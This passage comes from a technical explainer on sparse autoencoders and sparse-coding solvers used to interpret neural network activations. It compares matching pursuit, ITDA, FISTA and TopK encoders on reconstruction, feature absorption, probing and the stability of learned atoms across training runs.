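At the last step, g is the final residual, which is orthogonal to the atom just picked. The second term therefore vanishes, leaving the ordinary gradient step from the previous section, which holds the codes fixed. The same is true at earlier steps if the final residual is orthogonal to every atom chosen. Matching pursuit doesn't guarantee this, but *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) found that residuals were often nearly orthogonal to all the chosen atoms, so differentiating through the steps may change the updates only slightly.

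The codes determine which atoms move, so a wrong choice by the solver also affects the dictionary. In the three-atom example with x = (1, 1, 0), the solver picks d₃ and d₁ in two steps and leaves the residual (0, 0.28, −0.635). The gradient step then lowers the third entry of d₃, which turns the atom towards (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction of x. If d₃ reached that direction, it could reconstruct x exactly on its own, but it would represent the sum of two features. Whether this happens in a full training run depends on how often the features occur separately.

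### The case for overlapping atoms

A one-pass encoder does not subtract the part of the input that active atoms already account for, so guarantees for one-pass recovery require low coherence between atoms. Costa and colleagues argue that this pushes ordinary autoencoders to learn nearly orthogonal atoms, even when the features in the data overlap.

Hierarchies are their main example. Earlier work by Park and colleagues on language models had found that the directions for a general concept and its subtypes tend to be orthogonal, while concepts at the same level overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* turns this into a definition. If ℓ(i) is the level of concept i in the hierarchy, a dictionary is conditionally orthogonal when

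dᵢᵀdⱼ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j).

Concepts at the same level can overlap by any amount.

For example, let p = (1, 0, 0) stand for "animal", and let a = (0, 1, 0) and b = (0, 0.8, 0.6) stand for what distinguishes dogs and cats, respectively, from other animals. The activation p + 2a has inner products of 1, 2 and 1.6 with p, a and b. A TopK encoder with W = Dᵀ and k = 2 picks a and b and misses "animal". Matching pursuit picks a and subtracts 2a, and the remainder has an inner product of zero with b. It then picks p and reconstructs the activation exactly. As in the three-atom example, a trained W could also avoid the mistake.

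The team used cumulative coherence to test whether trained MP-SAEs behave like this. Atoms in the MP-SAE dictionaries overlapped more overall than those in ordinary autoencoders, but the atoms used for any one activation overlapped less. This held for images of handwritten digits, vision models and a small language model. The pattern is weak evidence that the network's own concepts are conditionally orthogonal, because the solver partly causes it. Once matching pursuit has subtracted an atom, any near-copy has an inner product close to zero with the residual, so the solver is unlikely to pick it next.

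### What the MP-SAE experiments found

The digit experiments applied the autoencoders directly to images from MNIST, a standard set of small images, instead of to a network's activations. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than four kinds of ordinary autoencoder at every L0 tested. With 10 active atoms, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The atoms that MP-SAE used most often looked like pen strokes, and those with the largest average weights looked like whole digits. The solver tended to pick whole-digit atoms in its first steps and add stroke atoms later. This coarse-to-fine order suggests a hierarchy, although a greedy solver always tends to start with the atoms that explain the most.

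The clearest evidence about features came from a synthetic test with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven of the features were parents, and three of those had three children each. Every activation contained one parent and at most one of its children, and the average L0 was 1.36. The team varied the overlap between features at the same level.

When sibling features had no overlap, ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed feature absorption. The child atoms contained part of the parent's direction, and the parent's weight was too low whenever a child was active. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided absorption in some runs but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features did not have. MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes exactly, both with no overlap and with an overlap of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the structure. At 0.9 all the methods did badly, and MP-SAE kept the levels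 separate but lost the overlaps between siblings.

This test suits matching pursuit well. The two active features are always orthogonal, so with the true dictionary the solver never picks a wrong atom, as it does in the three-atom example, where overlapping features are active together. The data also had no noise, and MP-SAE could stop once the residual was shorter than 0.05, so it could find the right number of features for each activation. The other autoencoders had only a target for the average L0.

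The team trained autoencoders on the final-layer activations of four vision models: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a plain vision transformer. The dictionaries had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions, and training took 50 passes through 1.3 million images, or about 17 billion activations for DINOv2. MP-SAE explained more variance than the other autoencoders at similar L0 on all four models. The team trained only one autoencoder for each setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

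Another experiment used models such as CLIP that map images and captions into one space. Each atom's score was its average weight on images divided by the sum of its average weights on images and captions. A score of 1 means that the atom responds only to images, and 0 only to text. Ordinary autoencoders had most atoms near the two extremes, while MP-SAE had many near the middle. *From Flat to Hierarchical* attributes this to the first steps removing what is specific to images or text and leaving the content they share. But an atom that fits leftover noise in both kinds of input would also score about 0.5, so the middling scores do not establish this explanation.

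### Changing L0 after training

At inference, an MP-SAE can take more or fewer steps than it took in training. On DINOv2 activations, its reconstruction error kept falling as L0 rose. The error of TopK autoencoders could rise once L0 passed its training value, and the error of ReLU autoencoders levelled off because they had no more active atoms to add.

The same happened on a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. The TopK autoencoder and the MP-SAE were both trained with an L0 of 100. With more than 100 atoms, the TopK error rose sharply, while the MP-SAE error continued to fall. Early in training, however, the MP-SAE error levelled off, so the extra steps became useful only once the dictionary had improved.

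This flexibility comes mostly from the solver, since Google DeepMind varied L0 in the same way by running gradient pursuit on the atoms of ordinary autoencoders.

### Reconstruction on a larger language model

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* includes an independent comparison on CLIP and Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model. It also introduces IHT-SAE, which refines a TopK encoder's code by repeatedly adjusting all the weights using the residual and then keeping the k largest. The comparison used 32 active atoms, dictionaries four times as wide as the activations, and three training runs per method. The loss columns show how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

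| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

IHT-SAE with 16 iterations takes about as much computation as MP-SAE with 32 steps. The two perform similarly on CLIP. On Qwen, MP-SAE adds less than half as much loss as any other method, though all the methods explain almost the same amount of variance. This is likely because a few very large weights dominate Qwen's activations. Every method can capture those weights, so they explain similar amounts of variance, but a greedy solver subtracts them first and can then use its later steps to fit the smaller features.

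These are large gains in preserving the model's predictions, but neither this comparison nor the MP-SAE team's own experiment on a language model tested whether the atoms match labelled concepts.

### Chanin's test on Gemma

David Chanin ran such a test in 2025 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on 300 million tokens. The solver stopped when the error reached a threshold or when it had taken a maximum number of steps. A threshold of 50 with a maximum of 300 steps gave an L0 of about 85, and a threshold of 30 with a maximum of 400 steps gave about 265. He also trained a version that always took 85 steps. For comparison, he trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders at the same two L0 values, with the same data and dictionary size.

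The MP-SAEs explained more variance than the other autoencoders at both values of L0, and the Matryoshka autoencoders explained the least. But on more than 140 sparse-probing tasks, all the MP-SAEs scored noticeably worse than the ordinary autoencoders, whether the probe used one atom or 16.

They also scored much worse on feature absorption, and the Matryoshka autoencoders scored best. Chanin used the absorption test from SAEBench, which first finds the atom most responsible for a concept. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains, the score is the share of the concept's examples that this atom misses but other atoms cover. If the atom for "begins with S" misses three of ten such words and other atoms cover all three, the score is 30 per cent.

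Absorption usually falls as L0 rises. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 atoms absorbed 22 to 32 per cent of first-letter examples at an L0 of 20 to 40. No TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 160 or more absorbed over 2.4 per cent. That study used different autoencoders and a slightly different measure, but it suggests that sparsity pressure would cause little absorption at an L0 of 265, and that something about the MP-SAE itself is a more likely cause.

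#### Training time

The MP-SAEs with an error threshold took about 24 hours to train on one H100 GPU, while an ordinary autoencoder took about two hours. Without a cap and a threshold, training could take more than 100 hours. The version with exactly 85 steps trained over three times as fast as the capped versions and reconstructed slightly better at the same L0, so Chanin recommends a fixed number of steps.

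Each greedy step requires a full encoder pass, and the steps must run in order, but Chanin notes that a better implementation might be faster. One option is to compute G, the table of inner products between atoms, once per batch, since training changes it after every batch. With 32,768 atoms, computing G takes as many multiplications as 32,768 encoder passes. A batch of 4,096 activations with 85 steps each would otherwise need about 348,000 passes, so using G would cut the solver's multiplications by a factor of about nine. Training time would fall by a smaller factor because training also involves other work. The table would occupy 4.3 gigabytes.

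### How a lower error can come with worse features

Absorption itself lowers the error. The earlier "short" example had an atom p for "begins with S" and a combined atom, (p + q)/√2, where q stands for the rest of the word's meaning. On the activation p + q, matching pursuit picks the combined atom because its inner product is 1.41, compared with 1 for p. This leaves no residual along p, so the solver can use its next step for a different feature and lower the error further.

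A one-pass encoder can also absorb features, but it has to learn weights that do so. To keep p inactive on "short", the row of W for p needs a negative component along q. It needs another for each word that absorbs the letter, and with more features than dimensions, these components interfere with other features. Matching pursuit gets the same effect by subtraction, without having to learn these components. This fits Chanin's suspicion that MP-SAEs absorb more because their encoder is more expressive.

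The synthetic tree may have hidden the problem because it gave parents and children independent strengths. Each strength averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a combined atom leaves a residual with an average length of about 0.2, four times the length at which the solver stops. Only separate atoms for parent and child reconstruct every activation exactly. In a language model, a word and its first letter may appear in nearly the same proportion every time, and then a combined atom adds almost no reconstruction error.

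Absorption may not be the only cause. On synthetic activations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that MP-SAEs also used chance overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. Atom length may also have contributed in the Gemma test, where Chanin did not hold it at 1 and it fell below 1 in the sparser MP-SAEs. An atom of length 0.9 removes only 81 per cent of the residual along its direction when the solver picks it. Chanin could not tell whether the shorter atoms helped avoid noise or lowered the error in some way that harms the features.

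He said the work was not a rigorous analysis. It covered one layer of one model, and its training set of 300 million tokens was small for an autoencoder. He did not examine whether MP-SAEs learn different features from ordinary autoencoders, and two other SAEBench tests were too slow to run. He could not rule out that the absorption score is invalid for MP-SAEs, although he saw no reason why it would be. For practical interpretability work, he recommended trying BatchTopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka autoencoders first. He still considered MP-SAEs promising for research on new designs and suggested combining them with Matryoshka training to reduce absorption.

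*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical and non-linear features, not as a better general-purpose autoencoder, and notes that it may be poorly suited to flat or categorical structure.

### ITDA: a dictionary of stored activations

Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), the method of Leask and colleagues, uses a greedy solver to decide which atoms the dictionary needs. Every atom is an activation that the model produced for a particular token in a particular prompt. The method works as follows:

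1. Start with a small dictionary, such as the most common activations, each scaled to length 1.
2. Take a new activation and code it with a fixed number of greedy steps.
3. If the squared error is above a threshold τ, scale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary, labelled with its prompt and token.
4. Repeat for the rest of the data, and remove duplicates that enter in the same batch.

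The method doesn't use gradients. The user chooses τ instead of the number of atoms, and a lower τ gives a larger dictionary and a lower error. The paper's text describes the solver as matching pursuit, but the pseudocode for building the dictionary uses orthogonal matching pursuit.

The result depends on both the solver and the order of the data. Two perpendicular features, e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), show this with two greedy steps and τ = 0.1. If the activations arrive in the order e₁, e₂, e₁ + e₂, ITDA stores the first two and reconstructs the third from them. If e₁ + e₂ comes first, ITDA stores the sum, scaled to length 1, and then e₁. When e₂ arrives, matching pursuit leaves a squared error of 0.25, so ITDA stores e₂ as a third atom. Orthogonal matching pursuit reconstructs e₂ exactly as the sum minus e₁, so ITDA doesn't store e₂.

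The example also shows the main weakness of stored activations. An activation usually contains several features, and ITDA has no step that separates them. It can isolate a feature only if some token's activation consists almost entirely of that feature. Leask and colleagues believe the order of the data could matter a great deal and suggest studying it further.

#### The saving in training time

Leask and colleagues say that ITDA trains in 1 per cent of the time an autoencoder needs. It reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the autoencoders in their comparison had used hundreds of millions. In their timings for GPT-2 Small, the speedup was smaller, at 15 to 60 times. ITDA took eight minutes on average, while autoencoders took two to eight hours on comparable hardware. This is still a large difference, especially for big models, where collecting activations takes a lot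 of compute, but it applies only to training.

#### Reconstruction and interpretability

On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved the models' predictions better than ReLU autoencoders, but not as well as TopK autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the available autoencoders. The comparison used ITDA dictionaries cut to a fixed size.

The ITDA paper reports automated interpretability scores comparable to those of autoencoders, but lists worse interpretability than recent autoencoders such as TopK as a limitation. It advises strong caution with all these scores. For example, ITDA weights can be negative, so selecting the strongest atoms for a sparse probe is not quite equivalent to doing so with an autoencoder. The paper does not recommend replacing good public autoencoders with ITDA where they exist.

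#### Llama 3.1

Because ITDA takes little compute, the researchers could build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, using a million activations and a consumer graphics card. The largest model with public autoencoders at the time had 27 billion parameters. The ITDA dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion-parameter model had 17,939 atoms.

They showed three of these atoms, chosen for interest. One responded to the word "How", another to words expressing surprise, and a third to offers of help, particularly with homework. Each atom is labeled with the text it was taken from, but the label can be misleading. The stored token for the surprise atom was "surprising", which matches its meaning, but for the homework atom it was "a", and only the surrounding sentence hinted at what the atom detects.

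Full decompositions are harder to read. For the word "clinical" in a text about repairing an aneurysm in a kidney artery, the strongest atom came from a phrase about "two clinical cases" of dental implants, with a weight of 5.1. An atom from a sentence about an *Adventure Time* Lego set appeared further down the list, with a weight of 0.85. The strong atoms make sense, but the weaker ones may only be correcting errors left by the earlier steps. The researchers did not run standard benchmarks on the two Llama models because collecting enough activations would have taken too many resources. Three chosen examples cannot show how many of the other atoms are interpretable.

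#### Comparing models by their dictionaries

Atoms from different models are not directly comparable as vectors, because each model has its own activation space. ITDA's labels are comparable, since the same token in the same prompt can enter both dictionaries. Leask and colleagues measure the similarity of two models by the Jaccard index of the labels:

(number of labels in both dictionaries) / (number of labels in at least one).

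The test used five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random start. The task was to match each layer of one copy to the same layer in another copy by choosing the most similar layer. The table shows each measure's accuracy.

| Measure | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
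| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |

SVCCA and CKA are standard measures that compare two sets of activations directly. Relative representations describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of example inputs, which makes them the method most similar to ITDA. ITDA performs only negligibly better than they do on the small model, but clearly better on the medium one.

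When the dictionaries from all layers of each model were combined, copies of the same architecture had a Jaccard index of 0.56 to 0.59, and a small and a medium model had 0.46 to 0.47. If the dictionaries are of equal size, two copies of the same architecture share about 73 per cent of their labels, and models of different sizes about 63 per cent. The measure distinguishes the architectures, but it compares which tokens were hard to reconstruct from earlier ones. Two models' dictionaries can contain the same token even if the models represent it with different features, so a high overlap does not show that their features match.

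## Whether different solvers find the same features

Two solvers using the same dictionary may choose different supports for the same activation. If a researcher learns a separate dictionary with each solver, the atoms may also differ.

### Measuring agreement

The Jaccard index, which ITDA uses to compare dictionaries, can also compare two supports. If two solvers each choose 100 atoms and share 80 of them, the index is 80/120, or 0.67. Two random sets of 100 atoms from a dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one atom on average. If the true support is known, researchers can also compute precision (the fraction of chosen atoms that are correct) and recall (the fraction of correct atoms that the solver chose).

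Two solvers can choose the same features and both be wrong. In the three-atom example with x = (1, 1, 0), orthogonal matching pursuit with two steps and a TopK encoder with W = Dᵀ both choose d₃ and one of the true atoms. If they break the tie in the same way, their Jaccard index is 1, but each has an index of only 1/3 with the true support. Features with tiny weights also affect the index as much as features with large ones, so two solvers could agree on every strong feature and still have a low index because they choose different weak ones.

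Atoms are harder to compare because their order in a dictionary is arbitrary. The usual method pairs them one to one, as the MCC does, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the matching with the highest average cosine similarity. Researchers often report the share of pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A simpler method takes each atom's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which lets several atoms match the same one.

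A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with a given atom. But the threshold can still match atoms that represent different features. An atom halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the combined atom for "short" in the absorption example would count as a match for the atom for "begins with S".

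### When solvers have to agree

If x is an exact sum of k atoms and the dictionary meets the coherence condition 2k < 1 + 1/μ, orthogonal matching pursuit and noiseless L1 minimisation choose the same support. A solver with an L1 penalty could still leave out features weaker than about λ.

Dictionaries for language models cannot meet this condition at the usual values of L0. With 100 active atoms, μ would have to be below 1/199, or about 0.005, but the Welch bound implies that μ is at least 0.019 for 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions.

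The restricted isometry property allows more active atoms, but a few overlapping atoms can break it. If two atoms have a cosine of c, the code with weights 1 and −1 on them has a squared length of 2, while its reconstruction has a squared length of 2 − 2c. The constant δ must therefore be at least c. One standard recovery theorem for L1 minimisation needs δ below 0.41 at order 2k, so it does not apply to a dictionary with even one pair of atoms whose cosine is 0.5. Learned dictionaries can easily contain such pairs, because related concepts overlap and absorption creates atoms that include one another's directions.

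These are worst-case conditions, so two solvers may agree on most inputs even when a dictionary does not meet them. However, real activations are not exact sums of k atoms, so an L1 solver and a greedy solver have different objectives, and even optimal solutions to the two objectives could use different atoms.

The closest test on real activations is in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which froze trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions and compared the encoder with three solvers at the same k. The first was orthogonal matching pursuit. The second, normalised iterative hard thresholding, adjusts all the weights with a gradient step and keeps the k largest. The third, CoSaMP, adds several atoms at a time, refits the weights and then drops all but k atoms.

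Orthogonal matching pursuit had 15 to 25 per cent less reconstruction error than the encoder in every setting, and did better than the other two solvers on activations that were not exactly k-sparse. All three solvers fit their weights by least squares or something close to it, and a given support (the set of chosen atoms) has only one least-squares error, so the differences in error suggest that the solvers often chose different atoms. The comparison did not measure overlap, however, and no published study appears to have directly measured how much the supports of different solvers overlap on real activations.

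### A test with known features and new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested solvers on synthetic activations, where the correct answer is known, and held some combinations of features out of the training data. An encoder can learn to rely on which features usually occur together, whereas a per-input solver uses only the activation and the dictionary.

For example, suppose three features have unit direction vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Each training input x contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, with strengths between 0 and 1, and the task is to tell whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. A linear classifier can do this perfectly by writing x as a combination of d₁ and d₂ and checking whether the weight on d₁ exceeds 0.5.

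Now test it on inputs with features 1 and 3. Since d₃ = −d₁ − d₂, an input with strengths z₁ and z₃ is

z₁d₁ + z₃d₃ = (z₁ − z₃)d₁ − z₃d₂.

The classifier uses z₁ − z₃ instead of z₁. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its accuracy falls from 100 to 62.5 per cent, and it misses three-quarters of the inputs where feature 1 is strong. A solver limited to two non-negative weights still finds the exact code.

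A more powerful encoder does not necessarily avoid this problem. In a similar three-feature example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to an autoencoder's encoder. The autoencoder then recovered the features almost perfectly for combinations seen in training, but it assigned every held-out input to one of those combinations.

The main experiments used a random dictionary and usually 10 active features per input, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. During training, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list. In the test for new combinations, it occurred only with features from the second half. The team compared several ways of computing the codes:

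- FISTA with the true dictionary, which they call the oracle;
- FISTA with a dictionary learned by alternating minimisation;
- autoencoders of four types (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit);
- FISTA with an autoencoder's frozen dictionary, starting either from zero or from the encoder's code.

They scored the codes by MCC. They also trained a classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5, and compared these classifiers with a linear probe on the raw activations.

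The oracle did well at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, with an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations. The paper gives two values for the oracle's lowest MCC, 0.95 in the results and 0.83 in the conclusion. It doesn't explain the difference, but the first may be for familiar combinations, which the results section plots, and the second for new ones, which the conclusion discusses. Either way, sparse inference still works on new combinations if the dictionary is correct.

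With 100 features in 47 dimensions, FISTA could also learn the dictionary. Its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to about 0.98 with 1,000. The TopK and ReLU autoencoders levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 activations, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. On new combinations, classifiers using the FISTA codes reached an accuracy of 0.88, the linear probe reached 0.68, and all the autoencoders did worse than the probe.

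### Swapping the encoder

To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the low MCC, the team replaced each encoder with FISTA but kept the autoencoder's dictionary. The MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where learning worked. Starting FISTA from the encoder's code made no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex objective.

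The choice of λ explains only a little of this. With 5,000 features, the best λ from a wide range gave FISTA an MCC of about 0.4 on ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, compared with about 0.25 for the encoders and about 0.95 for the oracle. The paper is inconsistent about whether replacing the encoders with FISTA helps. One passage reports no meaningful improvement and another reports a consistent one, though both note that a large gap remains.

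The autoencoders' atoms pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true atoms was only 0.2 to 0.35. The atoms had nearly the right lengths, and correcting the small differences did not improve the MCC.

The encoders also activated the wrong atoms. The table gives the results with 5,000 features, of which 10 were active.

| Encoder | Active atoms | Precision | Correct atoms per input |
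|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 120 | 0.009 | About 1 |
| JumpReLU | About 300 | 0.005 | About 1.5 |
| TopK | About 10 | 0.03 | About 0.3 |
| Random choice | 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The precision scores reported by Barin-Pacela and colleagues depend on the dictionary as well as the encoder, though they treat precision as a test of the encoder alone. They calculated it after matching learned atoms to true features. The average cosine was 0.35 or less, so many of those matches mean little, and even a perfect solver would score badly with such a dictionary.

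TopK does not fit the general conclusion at small sizes. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true atoms, and FISTA with that dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only half of the atoms TopK's encoder activated were correct, and its codes had an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45 in the test that varied the amount of data. If these figures come from comparable runs, the encoder was weaker than the dictionary, and replacing it with FISTA helped a great deal. The paper is also unclear about larger sizes, since its text reports that TopK's advantage disappears while a figure caption reports that its cosine stays above 0.9.

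The swap tests a finished dictionary, so it cannot show why the dictionary is bad. Vafaii and colleagues point out that an encoder's codes affect how the atoms are updated during training. A poor encoder could therefore produce a poor dictionary that no solver can repair afterwards. In the test with 100 features, FISTA learned accurate atoms from the same kind of data, which is consistent with this explanation, but it also used a different training procedure.

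An autoencoder's dictionary can still be a useful starting point for alternating minimisation. With 100 features, starting from the TopK dictionary raised the MCC from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. Starting from random atoms, the MCC was initially 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Both starts eventually led to the same MCC. With 5,000 or more features, neither start led to a good dictionary.

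### The collapse at large sizes

FISTA's advantage disappeared as the number of features grew. Learning had clearly failed by 5,000 features, where FISTA's atoms had an average cosine of about 0.25 with the true ones, and with 10,000 its MCC fell to about 0.3. The paper gives the limit for successful learning as 500 features in its results section and 1,000 in its conclusion, without explaining the difference. With 500 features, FISTA's accuracy on new combinations was 0.92 and the linear probe's was 0.83.

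Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. However, their comparison used only 5,000 training activations at every size. With 10 active features per input, each feature appeared about 100 times on average when there were 500 features, but about five times when there were 10,000. In the test with 100 features, FISTA learned the dictionary well when each feature appeared about 100 times, and badly when each appeared about 10 times.

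A dictionary with at least as many atoms as training activations can minimise the L1 objective on the training data by memorising the activations instead of finding features. It stores each activation as its own atom, scaled to length 1, and represents it with a single weight. No dictionary can do better because, by the triangle inequality, the weights of any code must add up to at least the length of its reconstruction, and storing the activations achieves this minimum. This doesn't prove that FISTA memorised the data, but a perfect optimiser could have failed in the same way, so the collapse is weak evidence about what the algorithm could do with more data.

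Learning with FISTA took about as long as training an autoencoder for up to 1,000 features, but it took up to 6,000 seconds with more features.

### Probing scores on Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then learned dictionaries for two language models, with 2,048 atoms for layer 4 of Pythia-70M and 16,384 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained classifiers on the codes for eight text-labelling tasks, such as identifying a news story's topic or a code sample's programming language. The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs.

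| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from FISTA with its learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Autoencoder codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. It beat raw activations on six, but by an average of only 0.17 points, or about two more correct answers per thousand.

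The classifiers could use the whole code, so these scores don't show whether single atoms match single concepts, or whether FISTA and TopK learned the same atoms. The tasks also didn't hold out combinations of concepts. According to the paper, no public natural-language benchmark does, so the failure seen in the synthetic tests remains untested on natural language.

### Two runs of the same method

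It is unclear whether anyone has directly matched the atoms that different solvers learn from a real model. Chanin did not do so when he tested matching pursuit on Gemma. According to *Shaped SAEs* (2026), the evidence shows that matching pursuit improves reconstruction but not probing or absorption scores. These differences suggest that the solvers learn different atoms, but the scores could also differ because the solvers compute different codes.

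A direct comparison of solvers would need a baseline, because two runs of the same method can also learn different atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms on a layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

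Paulo and Belrose matched the two sets of atoms with the Hungarian algorithm, and separately matched the rows of the encoder matrices. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the atoms were shared, and 30 per cent with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B. Most cosines were either high or low, so few borderline cases affect the result.

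Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the atoms in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched atoms had clear explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the atom was active. The atom it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

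The overlap fell as dictionaries grew or k increased, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 atoms, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other runs contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, about 75 per cent of the other runs did. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder rows to match.

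An atom counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The table compares autoencoder types at similar values of L0.

| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
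| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 autoencoder was the most consistent but explained the least variance. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of TopK atoms were still unstable.

Features that are consistent across runs aren't necessarily correct. Because "short" always starts with S, every run may learn an atom for "short" that absorbs the "starts with S" feature. TopK atoms were more stable across runs with k = 32 than with k = 80, but *Sparse but Wrong* argues that setting L0 too low makes atoms mix correlated features.

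### Why atoms can differ when the space is the same

Gerasimov and colleagues found that each run's unstable atoms lay mostly within a smaller part of the activation space, and that this part was similar in every run. The runs had divided up the same region in different ways, so unstable atoms are not simply noise.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same data exactly without sharing any features. In a plane, for example, one dictionary could have atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could have atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct every point using at most two non-negative weights. No atom in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any atom in the other, so no features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. If the model represents a concept such as the day of the week as a circle in this plane, neither dictionary is more correct than the other.

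Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, while atoms for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that every unstable atom in a language model has the same cause.

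On GPT-2, unstable atoms were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable atoms, and more often responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing stable atoms did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable atoms to allow for the difference in frequency.

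Researchers have tried several ways to make atoms more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a method by Fel and colleagues that ties atoms to examples in the data, and one by Wang and colleagues that gives the atoms a fixed order. Their own method pools the atoms from several runs, removes near-copies and starts a new autoencoder from the atoms that reappear most often. After brief further training, these autoencoders explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones and scored competitively on SAEBench. The method reduces instability but requires training several autoencoders.

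### High scores with random atoms

Two dictionaries can score similarly on the standard tests without sharing atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the controls mentioned in the first section on autoencoders with 73,728 atoms, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They froze the atoms, froze the encoder's weights, or kept each atom's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

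All three restricted versions remained competitive with ordinary autoencoders. The table shows the scores that the paper highlights.

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single-atom probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Two runs with frozen atoms and different seeds would have almost no atoms in common. If the starting directions are spread evenly, an atom from one run has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the nearest of the other run's 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two solvers found the same features.

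The restricted versions are only partly random. With frozen atoms, the encoder can still learn when each atom should be active, which is all a probe depends on. An atom that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its initial direction can also put up to 36 per cent of its squared length into a direction it learns. The results show that the tests cannot confirm that the atoms are right, but they do not show that an autoencoder learns nothing from training.

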